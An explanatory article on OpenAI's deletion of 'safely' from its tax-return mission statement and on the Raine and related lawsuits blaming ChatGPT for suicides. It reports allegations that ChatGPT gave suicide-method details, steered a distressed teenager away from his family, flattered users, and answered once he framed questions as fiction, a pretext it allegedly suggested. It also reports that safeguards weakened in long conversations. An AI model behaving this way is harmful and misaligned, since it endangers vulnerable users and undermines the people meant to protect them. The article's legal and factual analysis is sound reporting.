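# The product-safety lawsuits against OpenAI when "safely" left its mission statement

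## The change in OpenAI's mission statement and the law behind the suits

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and a nonprofit still controls it. Like most American tax-exempt organisations, that nonprofit must file a public return, Form 990, with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each year. The form includes a statement of the organisation's mission. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 gave the mission as building general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) that "safely benefits humanity", and described this work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 return gave it as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", without the word "safely" or the phrase about financial return.

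The change drew attention in February 2026, when OpenAI was already defending lawsuits from people who blame ChatGPT for a relative's death or for their own mental breakdown. The company contests these claims. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University who studies nonprofit accountability, wrote in the news site The Conversation that "OpenAI currently faces several lawsuits related to its products' safety, making this change newsworthy." His school reposted the article as *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. Ebrahim did not argue that the new wording had harmed anyone, or that a court should treat it as proof of a defect in ChatGPT.

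The Indian magazine The Week ran the article on 15 February as *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026), and Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, reprinted it two days later. On 23 February, Catherina Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026), in Fortune, credited Ebrahim with noticing the change first. That credit is doubtful, because the software developer Simon Willison had posted the old and new texts side by side on 13 February in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (2026), and Ebrahim himself acknowledged that "highly specialized outlets" had reported the deletion.

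### The wording in nine tax returns

ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page in the news organisation's database of charity filings, lists the nonprofit's nine public returns for 2016 to 2024. Willison and Gioino each copied out the mission from these returns. Their transcriptions match the three most recent returns, which are the two already quoted and OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022.

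| Tax year | Stated purpose | "Safely"? | Other safety wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | To advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole | No | "help the world build safe AI technology" |
| 2018–2019 | The same, without a closing passage on sharing plans openly | No | The same |
| 2020 | The same, without "as a whole" | No | The same |
| 2021 | To build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | No | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
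| 2022–2023 | To build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Yes | The same as 2021 |
| 2024 | To ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | No | None |

"Safely" therefore appears in two of the nine returns. OpenAI added it in the return for 2022, the year it launched ChatGPT, and removed it two returns later. Gioino wrote that the word was in every filing before its removal, which her own table contradicts. Her headline also counts six changes to the mission, but the table has six versions and so only five changes. These errors matter because they make "safely" look like a founding promise.

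The mission statement in all eight earlier returns referred in some form to "safe AI technology" and included the phrase about financial return. The 2024 return has neither. Both passages had been there longer than the word "safely," so by that measure their removal is the larger change.

Elsewhere in the 2022 return, OpenAI wrote that its related companies were legally bound to pursue the mission, for instance by following "uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit". In the corresponding passage for 2023, it still described the companies as bound to the mission but left out the words about safety. OpenAI dropped that clause a year before it dropped "safely", and neither Ebrahim nor Gioino mentioned it. The 2024 return still contains the old wording in its account of the year's work, where OpenAI explained that it had set up a Safety and Security Committee in recognition of the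 importance of building AI "that safely benefits humanity". Gioino's statement that OpenAI had removed all references to safety is therefore correct about the mission statement but not about the return as a whole.

Willison pointed out that the mission statement has some legal force, since the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose and deserves its tax exemption. A family suing over a death has no part in that decision.

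### Where the new sentence came from

For several years, OpenAI used the new mission statement in public while giving the IRS a different one, until its tax return for 2024 brought the two into line. OpenAI's Charter, which sets out the principles it intends to follow in carrying out its mission, gives that mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter page is undated, but Euronews (2026) dates the text to 2018.

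The tax return includes the mission from the Charter but not the sentence that follows it, which begins with a promise to attempt to build "safe and beneficial AGI". The Charter also has a later section on long-term safety.

OpenAI has explained the wording, though not in response to the February reports. In a post of 27 December about why its corporate structure had to change, OpenAI (2024) wrote "We rephrased our mission" and dated the change to the present words to 2019. According to the post, the company then planned to pursue that mission chiefly by trying to build "safe AGI" and sharing its benefits widely. The company added that its words and approach had changed to serve the same goal of benefiting humanity. The 2019 date is hard to reconcile with the 2018 Charter, but on either date the sentence is much older than the restructuring. The remark comes from the post that set out the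 restructuring plan, ten months before the company carried it out, and not from the announcement of the restructuring, as Gioino wrote. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the October 2025 announcement, contains the mission in its present form and doesn't comment on any rewording.

Both articles take OpenAI's side of the story from the same December 2024 post. Ebrahim acknowledged that OpenAI still mentions safety when it discusses the mission on its website, and quoted the line "It requires simultaneously advancing AI's capability, safety, and positive impact in the world." OpenAI published that line almost eleven months before it signed the altered return, so the line cannot be a reply to criticism of the change. Neither article has a comment from OpenAI on why the tax return changed when it did. OpenAI has since kept the shorter wording. Its *Our principles*, from April 2026, begins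 its list of principles with the mission, without "safely", and Euronews noted the contrast with the explicit promise of safety in the 2018 text.

### Ebrahim's case against the change

Ebrahim's argument begins with the $6.6 billion that investors put into OpenAI in late 2024, on terms that would turn the investment into debt unless the company became a more conventional for-profit business. OpenAI made that change in October 2025. Its tax return the next month no longer included "safely" or the disclaimer about financial return, and the technology newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its "mission alignment" team. Ebrahim took these changes together as an explicit signal that OpenAI now ranked profit above the safety of its products.

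He also argued that if neither the nonprofit's mission nor the business's mentions safety, it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety, especially since almost the same people sit on both. He acknowledged that the restructuring agreement has its own safety conditions, but he still saw governance failures by both OpenAI's board, which had apparently abandoned its safety mission, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had allowed it to.

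The history of the wording weakens the first half of this. OpenAI did not draft a new purpose in 2025 to please its investors; it copied out a sentence it had used in public since about 2018. Nor did the nonprofit stop paying for safety research. Of the $7.6 million in grants on its 2024 return, about $4.9 million went to universities and other research groups for "superalignment", OpenAI's name for work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. (That work concerns future systems. It has little to do with how a chatbot treats a distressed user today.)

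But OpenAI has not explained the timing. It kept the older text in its returns for years after adopting the new one elsewhere, then replaced it three weeks after the restructuring. The removal of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" fits Ebrahim's reading better than the removal of "safely" does, because a business that has just issued ordinary shares can hardly keep describing itself in those words. His point about accountability does not depend on OpenAI's motive, so the fact that the new wording is years old does not rebut it.

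### Who files the form and who sells ChatGPT

The filer of the 2024 return is "OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc", where "fka" means "formerly known as". This is the nonprofit founded in 2015, which took its new name on 28 October 2025. For 2024 it reported one employee and revenue of $691,271, nearly all of it from investments and none from services. By OpenAI's own count, more than 300 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the end of that year, but the income from those users did not go to the nonprofit.

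In its 2022 tax return, OpenAI listed ChatGPT among the achievements of its for-profit arm, OpenAI, L.P. This was a "capped-profit" company, which limits what investors can earn, and the nonprofit governed it through its board. By 2024 a chain of limited liability companies had replaced it. Since the restructuring, the business has been OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft owns roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors own the remaining 47%.

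The Foundation has given up most of the economic interest in OpenAI Group, but it alone appoints every director and can replace them at any time. Ebrahim lists this power among the restructuring's safeguards. Yet Ebrahim also inferred from the Foundation's 26% stake that the nonprofit had given up nearly three-quarters of its control, which confuses control with ownership.

Under this division, the mission statement in the tax return belongs to the Foundation, but the business below it sells ChatGPT. OpenAI says the Foundation and OpenAI Group have the same mission, and in all three of the latest returns it described its related companies as legally bound to pursue the nonprofit's mission. A plaintiff who wanted to use the Foundation's words against the seller of ChatGPT would still have to connect the two organizations.

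### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI's Charter gives the mission in its present words |
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in most of the conversations at issue |
| 13 November 2024 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signs the return for 2023, with "safely" |
| 27 December 2024 | OpenAI publishes the post with the "rephrased" remark |
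| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI completes its restructuring |
| 17 November 2025 | Altman signs the return for 2024, without "safely"; it becomes public the same month |
| 3 February 2026 | A court order brings the California suits together in one coordinated proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* |
| 13–23 February 2026 | Willison, Ebrahim and Gioino publish |

The dates limit what the change in wording can prove. GPT-4o had been on the market for six months when Altman signed the return for 2023, and for a full year after that, OpenAI's most recent return still contained "safely". Most of the conversations behind the suits took place in that period. The deletion cannot have caused the harm that the plaintiffs describe. If OpenAI relaxed its safety work on GPT-4o, as some plaintiffs allege, it did so while the mission statement on its tax return still included the words "safely benefits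 humanity".

### What the plaintiffs have to prove

Ebrahim listed psychological manipulation, wrongful death, assisted suicide and negligence among the plaintiffs' claims, and Gioino added involuntary manslaughter and product liability. Assisted suicide and manslaughter are crimes, which only a prosecutor can charge. These suits are civil cases, in which private people ask for money and sometimes for an order that OpenAI change its product. Most of the claims come from California law and are easier to understand when applied to an ordinary product than to a chatbot.

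Suppose a company sells an electric heater without a switch that cuts the power if it tips over. One night a heater tips over onto a curtain, and its owner dies in the fire.

Under **strict product liability**, the owner's family have to show that the heater had a defect and that the defect was a substantial cause of the death. They do not have to show that the company was careless. They allege a design defect, because every heater of that model lacks the switch. California has had two tests for a design defect since its Supreme Court decided *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978, and a plaintiff can prove a defect under either.

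Under the consumer-expectations test, jurors decide whether the heater performed as safely as an ordinary user would expect when using it in a way the maker intended or could foresee. They rely on common experience, so the test works best for products whose safety ordinary people can judge. The risk-benefit test is for harder cases. Once the family have shown that the design helped cause the death, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how likely and how grave the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, what it would have cost, and how it would have affected the product's usefulness. The company's case is very hard to make if a cheap switch would have left the heater working just as well. With a chatbot, the equivalent of the switch would be a safeguard that OpenAI could have built, and the two sides will probably disagree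 about how much it would have reduced the chatbot's usefulness.

Strict liability applies to products, not services, so chatbot plaintiffs, unlike the heater family, must first persuade a court that ChatGPT, or the part of it they complain about, is a product.

**Failure to warn** concerns what the company told its customers. Even a heater with the best possible design may need a label warning users to keep it away from curtains. In the strict-liability version of this claim, the company is liable for not warning of a danger that it knew about, or could have known about from the best science available at the time of sale, if ordinary users would not have recognised that danger. The negligence version depends on whether a reasonable manufacturer would have given the warning.

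A general **negligence** claim concerns the conduct of the people who made the heater. The family must show that the company owed the owner a duty of reasonable care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused the death. If the company's engineers had reported fires in testing and managers shipped the heater anyway to catch the winter season, that could be the most important evidence in a negligence case. It would count for little under the consumer-expectations test, which concerns how the heater performed.

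The **Unfair Competition Law (UCL)** is a California statute that prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. If the company had advertised the heater as safe to leave on overnight, a buyer who lost money as a result could ask for a refund and an order to stop the advertisements. The UCL does not provide compensation for an injury or a death. Its "unlawful" branch lets a plaintiff base a claim on violations of other statutes, including criminal ones, which is one way a civil complaint can allege a crime such as aiding a suicide.

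In a **wrongful-death** action, the owner's close relatives seek compensation for what they themselves have lost, such as financial support and companionship. A **survival** action continues the claim the owner could have brought had he lived, and any money goes to his estate or heirs. Families normally bring both, and they must still establish that the company is liable under one of the theories above, such as defective design or negligence. In California, punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the plaintiff, are available in the survival action but not in the wrongful-death action. They require clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud, a higher standard than applies to the rest of the case. Someone who escaped the fire with burns would need neither action and would sue in their own name, as the ChatGPT users who survived their breakdowns have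 done.

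## Raine v. OpenAI: a teenager's death and the charge of an abandoned safety mission

Matthew and Maria Raine, a California couple, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their suit is the earliest in the coordinated proceeding. By October they were accusing OpenAI of abandoning its "safety mission", nearly four months before anyone reported the new wording in the tax return.

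The *First Amended Complaint*, signed by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, on 22 October 2025, is the fullest version of their case. It presents only the family's side. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, and it objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint included only selective portions of his chats.

### Seven months of conversations

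According to his parents, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He asked about geometry, Spanish verbs, driving rules for teenagers and how to get into medical school. Late that autumn he began writing about loneliness and anxiety, and about feeling nothing after his grandmother and his dog died. In December he wrote that when his anxiety was bad, it calmed him to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT's reply treated this as a common way of coping. His parents say that a trusted person might have urged him to get professional help.

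The Raines allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT answered Adam's questions about suicide methods in detail. He described four attempts to the chatbot between 22 March and 4 April, and uploaded photographs of his injuries. ChatGPT suggested medical attention after two of these attempts. But the Raines quote other replies that they say cut him off from his family. When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to. After he had a difficult talk with his mother, it told him it would be "wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain.

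In his last days, ChatGPT offered to help him write a letter to his parents. They allege that it also gave him a technical assessment of his preparations from a photograph in his final hours. His mother found him a few hours later, on 11 April. His parents learned what the conversations contained only when they searched his devices.

Adam spent under an hour a day on ChatGPT in December and nearly four hours a day by March. In his final weeks he sent more than 300 messages in a single day. Elsewhere, the Raines give a figure of more than 650 a day, which appears to include ChatGPT's replies.

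### What the monitoring software recorded

OpenAI runs moderation software that estimates the likelihood that a message or image involves self-harm, violence or sexual content. The Raines allege that this software assessed everything Adam sent and flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details from earlier conversations, had recorded that he was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline". No safeguard ended a conversation, alerted his parents or forced a handover to human help.

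The figure of 23 messages helps the Raines most, because OpenAI could hardly call a warning at that level ambiguous. The total of 377 is weaker evidence, because the software was no more than 50% confident in more than half of those messages, and a system that cut people off at that level would probably interrupt many harmless conversations. The photograph that Adam uploaded on his last night scored 0% for self-harm risk, so an automatic cut-off based on the score for that image would have missed it. The Raines cite OpenAI's documentation for the claim that the software can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy, but the photograph's score suggests that it did far worse that night.

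They also count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, about six times as many. That ratio proves little by itself, because a reply that gives a suicide helpline number also mentions suicide, and OpenAI says ChatGPT pointed Adam towards help more than 100 times.

It is also unclear how much anyone at OpenAI could see while Adam was alive. The Raines say that the software tracked his crisis in real time. But they also say that an analysis of his whole conversations "would have revealed" the warning signs, which suggests that OpenAI did not run one. If OpenAI had such a tool and did not use it, that supports the claim that ChatGPT lacked a feasible safeguard, but it does not show that any employee knew about Adam.

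To show that a safer design was possible, the Raines point out that ChatGPT refuses requests for the full text of recent copyrighted books. They argue that OpenAI could have built the same barrier for suicide. But in their examples ChatGPT declines a request without ending the conversation, and one of the refusals they quote ends with an offer to help with something else. The comparison is therefore good support for a rule against discussing suicide methods, which would have dealt with the gravest allegations, but weaker support for automatically ending conversations, which the Raines also want.

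### The rules on self-harm, 2022 to 2025

The central claim of the amended complaint is that OpenAI deliberately loosened ChatGPT's rules on self-harm twice to keep people talking. The first rules were short behaviour guidelines from July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI replaced them in May 2024 with the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, and revised the Model Spec in February 2025.

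| Version | On self-harm content | On users in distress |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" | The Raines quote no separate instruction |
| May 2024 | Do not "encourage or enable self-harm" | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | The same ban, but self-harm is not on the list of "disallowed content" and comes under "Take extra care in risky situations" | Acknowledge feelings, gently encourage further support, give crisis resources, and "never change or quit the conversation" |

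The text of the 2022 rule is narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the Raines take it to be. It covered requests for a certain kind of content and gave "I can't answer that" as a sample refusal. A request for instructions would probably have fallen under it. But a teenager who wrote that life felt meaningless was not asking for such content, and the passage the Raines quote did not require ChatGPT to turn him away.

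OpenAI published the May 2024 version five days before it released GPT-4o. The Raines argue that this version gave ChatGPT an impossible task by requiring it to keep talking about self-harm without reinforcing it. They add that OpenAI instructed the model to "assume best intentions" and forbade it to ask users what they meant. On their reading, ChatGPT had to refuse dangerous requests but could not find out which ones were dangerous.

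According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, a member of OpenAI's safety team told The New York Times before the suit that users who bring up suicide find it jarring when the chatbot cuts them off, so OpenAI trained it to continue the conversation while directing them to resources such as helplines. This reasoning deserves some weight, because someone who has just confided a suicidal thought and meets a flat refusal may not confide it again. But it doesn't extend from staying with a person in distress to answering questions about methods, and OpenAI's own rules still forbade ChatGPT to enable self-harm.

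The February 2025 version was the only one of these changes made while Adam was a regular user. His parents say that his use then "skyrocketed", from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and that his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The timing suggests a link, but his crisis was deepening in the same weeks, which alone could have led him to write more. The Raines will also need evidence that OpenAI changed the model itself in February, because a new rulebook does not alter a chatbot's behaviour until the company trains or instructs the model to follow it.

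The Raines argue that ChatGPT followed these rules with Adam rather than broke them. They say the February text sets out a three-step pattern, in which the chatbot acknowledges the user's emotion, offers reassurance and keeps the conversation going, and that replies from his final days match it. When Adam wrote that he did not want his parents to blame themselves, ChatGPT expressed sympathy, assured him that he owed them nothing, and offered to help with the letter.

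But in the same document, OpenAI also told its models to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior" and giving advice that could lead to immediate physical harm. By the Raines' own account, ChatGPT did both. If the chatbot was breaking its rules, the fault lay in how well OpenAI had trained it to follow them. The loss of the 2022 rule then matters less, because a model that broke these rules might have broken that one too. The Raines respond that instructing the model never to leave the conversation made such breaches predictable.

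Either version could support a claim of defective design. The deliberate version matters more for punitive damages, which require something much worse than a failed safeguard.

The amended complaint dates OpenAI's removal of the refusal rule to May 2024 in its factual chapters, but to February 2025 in its strict liability claim. If the May date is right, OpenAI had already dropped the rule when Adam started using ChatGPT regularly. His parents can still argue that OpenAI should have kept it, but not that OpenAI removed a protection he had been relying on.

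### The week of safety testing

The Raines trace the new rules to a hurried launch. The day after they sued, Arshad (2025) reported in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that the family's lawyers expected to prove OpenAI had rushed the chatbot to market to make billions.

The Raines say Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later that year, but they say Altman moved the launch to 13 May and the company then squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. They also say Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or cause harm. Within a year, the Raines add, investors' valuation of OpenAI rose from $86 billion to $300 billion.

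Some of their support comes from people inside the company. One employee later said that OpenAI "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, resigned the day after the release. Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team, left a few days later and publicly complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

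This is good evidence of haste, but its connection to Adam's death is less direct. The Raines rely on unnamed "reports" for their claim that testing took a single week, so they will need OpenAI's internal schedules or witnesses from the time. The team that called the process "squeezed" evaluates catastrophic risks, and Leike's team worked on controlling future systems. Neither team was responsible for checking how GPT-4o would respond to a distressed teenager over several months. The Raines would have to show that a longer review would have included that kind of test and found the problem.

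Adam also died almost eleven months after the launch, which gave OpenAI time to find and fix what it had missed. That makes the hurried week less important as a cause, but it strengthens a different charge, that the company kept selling GPT-4o without fixing faults it knew about or should have discovered.

### The fall from 100% to 73.5%

The most concrete evidence about testing comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o. The card, published on 7 August 2025, reports on the model's testing and risks. The Raines cite two scores it gives for GPT-4o.

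In the simpler test, the tester sends the model a single harmful request and records the answer. GPT-4o scored 100% in the category for self-harm instructions. In the other test, the tester and the model exchange several messages in the same conversation, as ordinary users do. There GPT-4o scored 73.5% in the same category, failing about one time in four.

The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single requests, although it had built the model for long conversations. If so, a perfect score on these easier tests would have hidden the weakness Adam encountered. The inference fits their account of the chats, in which ChatGPT sometimes resisted a question at first but answered when Adam pressed it.

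Two sets of test questions can differ in difficulty as well as length, so longer conversations may not account for the whole drop. The 73.5% score also depends on which conversations the testers chose, so it does not mean that one in four real conversations about self-harm went wrong. The system card dates from fifteen months after the launch, and the Raines write only that it "suggests" how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o. They would have to prove what the company did in May 2024. Still, testing a second and third message required no scientific discovery, so if OpenAI had not done it before the launch, the Raines have a strong argument that it could have.

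On the day Adam's parents sued, OpenAI published a blog post acknowledging that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. The company explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The failure-to-warn claims depend crucially on when OpenAI found this out, but the company wrote only that it had learned it "over time". If OpenAI knew by the winter of 2024–25, it could have warned Adam's parents before the worst of his conversations.

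The Raines cite this admission as proof that OpenAI knew of a defect, but later call the talk of degrading safeguards a "distraction" from the company's decision to remove the refusal rule. A plaintiff can argue both, but a jury may still want to know which one explains the replies Adam received.

### The seven claims and what the Raines want

The Raines sue for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. They also bring a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, a wrongful-death action and a survival action.

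Under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), the Raines allege that OpenAI broke the criminal law against aiding or encouraging a suicide and practised psychology without a licence. They also accuse it of marketing GPT-4o as safe while hiding its failures. Adam had paid for a ChatGPT subscription since at least January 2025, which gives them the financial loss the statute requires.

The plaintiffs want damages and a court order that would change ChatGPT for everyone. The order would require OpenAI to verify users' ages, get parental consent for minors, and block requests for suicide methods in a way no user can bypass. ChatGPT would also have to end conversations automatically when such methods come up, and OpenAI would have to report to parents and undergo quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

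OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Edelson PC dismissed them as cosmetic and wrote that they did not alert parents when a child discussed suicide. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes safety notifications that parents receive about a teenager's use, and new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. The controls remain optional, so the Raines' objection that a parent must find them and switch them on still applies.

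### How the Raines use the mission

The Raines sued Altman and three OpenAI entities: OpenAI OpCo, LLC, which developed and sold ChatGPT; OpenAI Holdings, LLC, which owned the underlying technology; and OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that files the tax return with the mission statement. They say they named the nonprofit as the parent that established the "core safety mission it ultimately betrayed".

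One chapter of the amended complaint is headed "OpenAI Abandoned Its Safety Mission to Win the AI Race". It begins with the founding of the nonprofit in 2015 and its promise to "benefit" everyone, then moves to 2019, when OpenAI created its capped-profit company to secure investment from Microsoft. It then covers the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 and his return five days later. Adam D'Angelo, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, stayed on the board, although the Raines write that all of them lost their seats. The chapter's account ends with the launch of GPT-4o, and the Raines call Adam Raine's death the "inevitable result" of these choices.

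The Raines quote the mission words "benefits all of humanity", which OpenAI has kept. The phrase appears in the Charter, which the Raines wrongly date to the 2015 founding, and in the 2024 tax return. They did not cite OpenAI's most recent return as of October 2025, which still contained "safely benefits humanity" and would have suited their argument better. They could not have complained about the deletion, because Altman signed the 2024 return that removed "safely" 26 days after their lawyers signed the amended complaint.

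The plaintiffs write that OpenAI's mission "changed in 2019", but OpenAI first put "safely" in its tax return for 2022. On their account, then, it added the word three years after it had begun to give up on safety. If they are right, the public could learn little about OpenAI's behavior from the word's presence, and may not learn much more from its absence.

None of the seven claims mentions the mission, although each incorporates the complaint's earlier chapters. Those chapters use the mission as background and to suggest a motive, that OpenAI knew safety was supposed to come first and chose growth. The Raines also allege that the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., is responsible for publishing the Model Spec, which may prove more useful in court. If they can show that the Model Spec shaped ChatGPT's design, they could connect the nonprofit to the product Adam used without relying on its mission statement.

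### OpenAI's answer and the family's reply

In August 2025 OpenAI offered its sympathy and said it was reviewing the suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The company filed its answer on 25 November.

OpenAI's main defence is that ChatGPT did not cause the death. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the filing, which says Adam had told the chatbot that he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. In his last weeks, according to the filing, he wrote that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and been ignored. OpenAI's lawyers added that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

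OpenAI also answered that Adam had obtained detailed information about suicide from other sources, including another AI platform and a website on the subject. The Shib Daily's *OpenAI Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safety Before Fatal Suicide Case* adds a claim that he was taking medication that may have worsened his suicidal thoughts. If a jury accepts all this, it could conclude that Adam would probably have died even if ChatGPT had refused every question.

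The Raines' own document supports some of this defence, quoting Adam writing in April that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But under California law, they have to prove only that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death, not the sole cause, and a person's earlier illness does not rule that out. The Raines can concede that Adam was already vulnerable and argue that this made ChatGPT's replies more dangerous.

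The figure of 100 referrals is harder to assess. The Raines say that ChatGPT sometimes offered "perfunctory" crisis resources and gentle suggestions before continuing the conversation, and that it often gave no warning at all. Their account may be compatible with the figure. The transcripts should show whether the referrals came at the most dangerous moments and what ChatGPT wrote next. OpenAI filed them under seal in November, citing their sensitivity, and reported in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

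OpenAI's other main defence is that Adam misused the product. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT’s responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen’s suicide* quotes the company as attributing his death at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*, OpenAI said he broke its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that the company also cited its terms of use, under which use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk" and users agree not to treat its output as their only source of truth.

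Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Claims Journal reported. He also said OpenAI and Altman "have no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life".

The claim that Adam's use was unforeseeable looks weak. OpenAI had been publishing instructions for conversations with suicidal users since May 2024, so it expected them. The company also knew that children used ChatGPT, and a rule requiring a parent's permission does little if nobody checks for it. The liability limits in the terms of use may not bind Adam's estate, because California lets minors, or their heirs if they die, withdraw from most contracts.

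OpenAI's argument that Adam bypassed its safeguards is stronger. He sometimes got answers by presenting his questions as research for a fictional character. The Raines reply that ChatGPT gave him the idea. They allege that in March it offered to help if he was asking for a piece of writing, and added that it was there for him if his reasons were personal. They say he then told it he was building a character, and it answered. If the full transcript confirms this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that he defeated a safeguard. It would have a better case if he had been using the same pretext for months before ChatGPT suggested it.

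### Where the case stands

The suit is still pending. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen M. Murphy, in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), added it to the coordinated proceeding over the Raines' opposition. He also stayed every case until a judge was appointed to run the proceeding. The stay barred new motions over evidence and further challenges to the complaints, but the two sides still had to try to settle existing disputes about the evidence they had exchanged. The order does not set a trial date for the Raines. On 27 February OpenAI wrote that it expected the new judge to be appointed within days, but it gave no trial date either.

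## Five more suits over the deaths of ChatGPT users

On 6 November 2025, ten weeks after the Raines sued, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI and Altman in California. Bereaved relatives brought four of them, and surviving users brought the other three. Another bereaved mother sued in January 2026. The Tech Justice Law Project had helped prepare the Raines' original complaint, and the new suits repeat many of its allegations about the launch of GPT-4o and its rules on self-harm.

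| Suit | Who sued, where and when | Who died |
|---|---|---|
| Shamblin | Kirk and Alicia Shamblin, his parents; Los Angeles, 6 November 2025 | Zane Shamblin, 23, of Texas, on 25 July 2025 |
| Lacey | Cedric Lacey, his father; San Francisco, 6 November 2025 | Amaurie Lacey, 17, of Georgia, on 2 June 2025 |
| Enneking | Karen Enneking, his mother; San Francisco, 6 November 2025 | Joshua Enneking, 26, of Florida, in August 2025 |
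| Fox | Kate Fox, his wife; Los Angeles, 6 November 2025 | Joe Ceccanti, 48, of Oregon, in 2025 |
| Gray | Stephanie Gray, his mother; Los Angeles, January 2026 | Austin Gordon, 40, of Colorado, in November 2025 |

The lawyers soon asked for one judge to handle the suits. In their petition, which accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), they blamed the same features of GPT-4o in every case: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, a habit of prolonging conversations, and round-the-clock availability. They also blamed its sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong or in danger.

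The petition gives Joshua Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another. He was almost certainly 26. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) also gave that age when it announced the suits, and 32 is the age of Hannah Madden, a surviving user whose case the same petition summarises.

### Shamblin: one user before and after GPT-4o

Zane Shamblin was studying computer science at Texas A&M University when he began using ChatGPT in October 2023, according to his parents in the Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026). At first he asked about algorithms and coursework. In November he asked ChatGPT how it was going, and it answered that it was "just a computer program" and had no feelings. He did not use ChatGPT while he was home for Christmas.

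In late January 2024, he wrote that he struggled with overthinking and kept putting off finding a therapist, although his father had offered to help. ChatGPT encouraged him to see one and suggested how he might explain what he wanted.

By the end of that year, ChatGPT was writing to him in slang, with misspellings and a nickname, and saving details about him for later conversations. He had become anxious and depressed. He stopped cooking and no longer wanted to go to the gym with his father. In December a doctor prescribed antidepressants.

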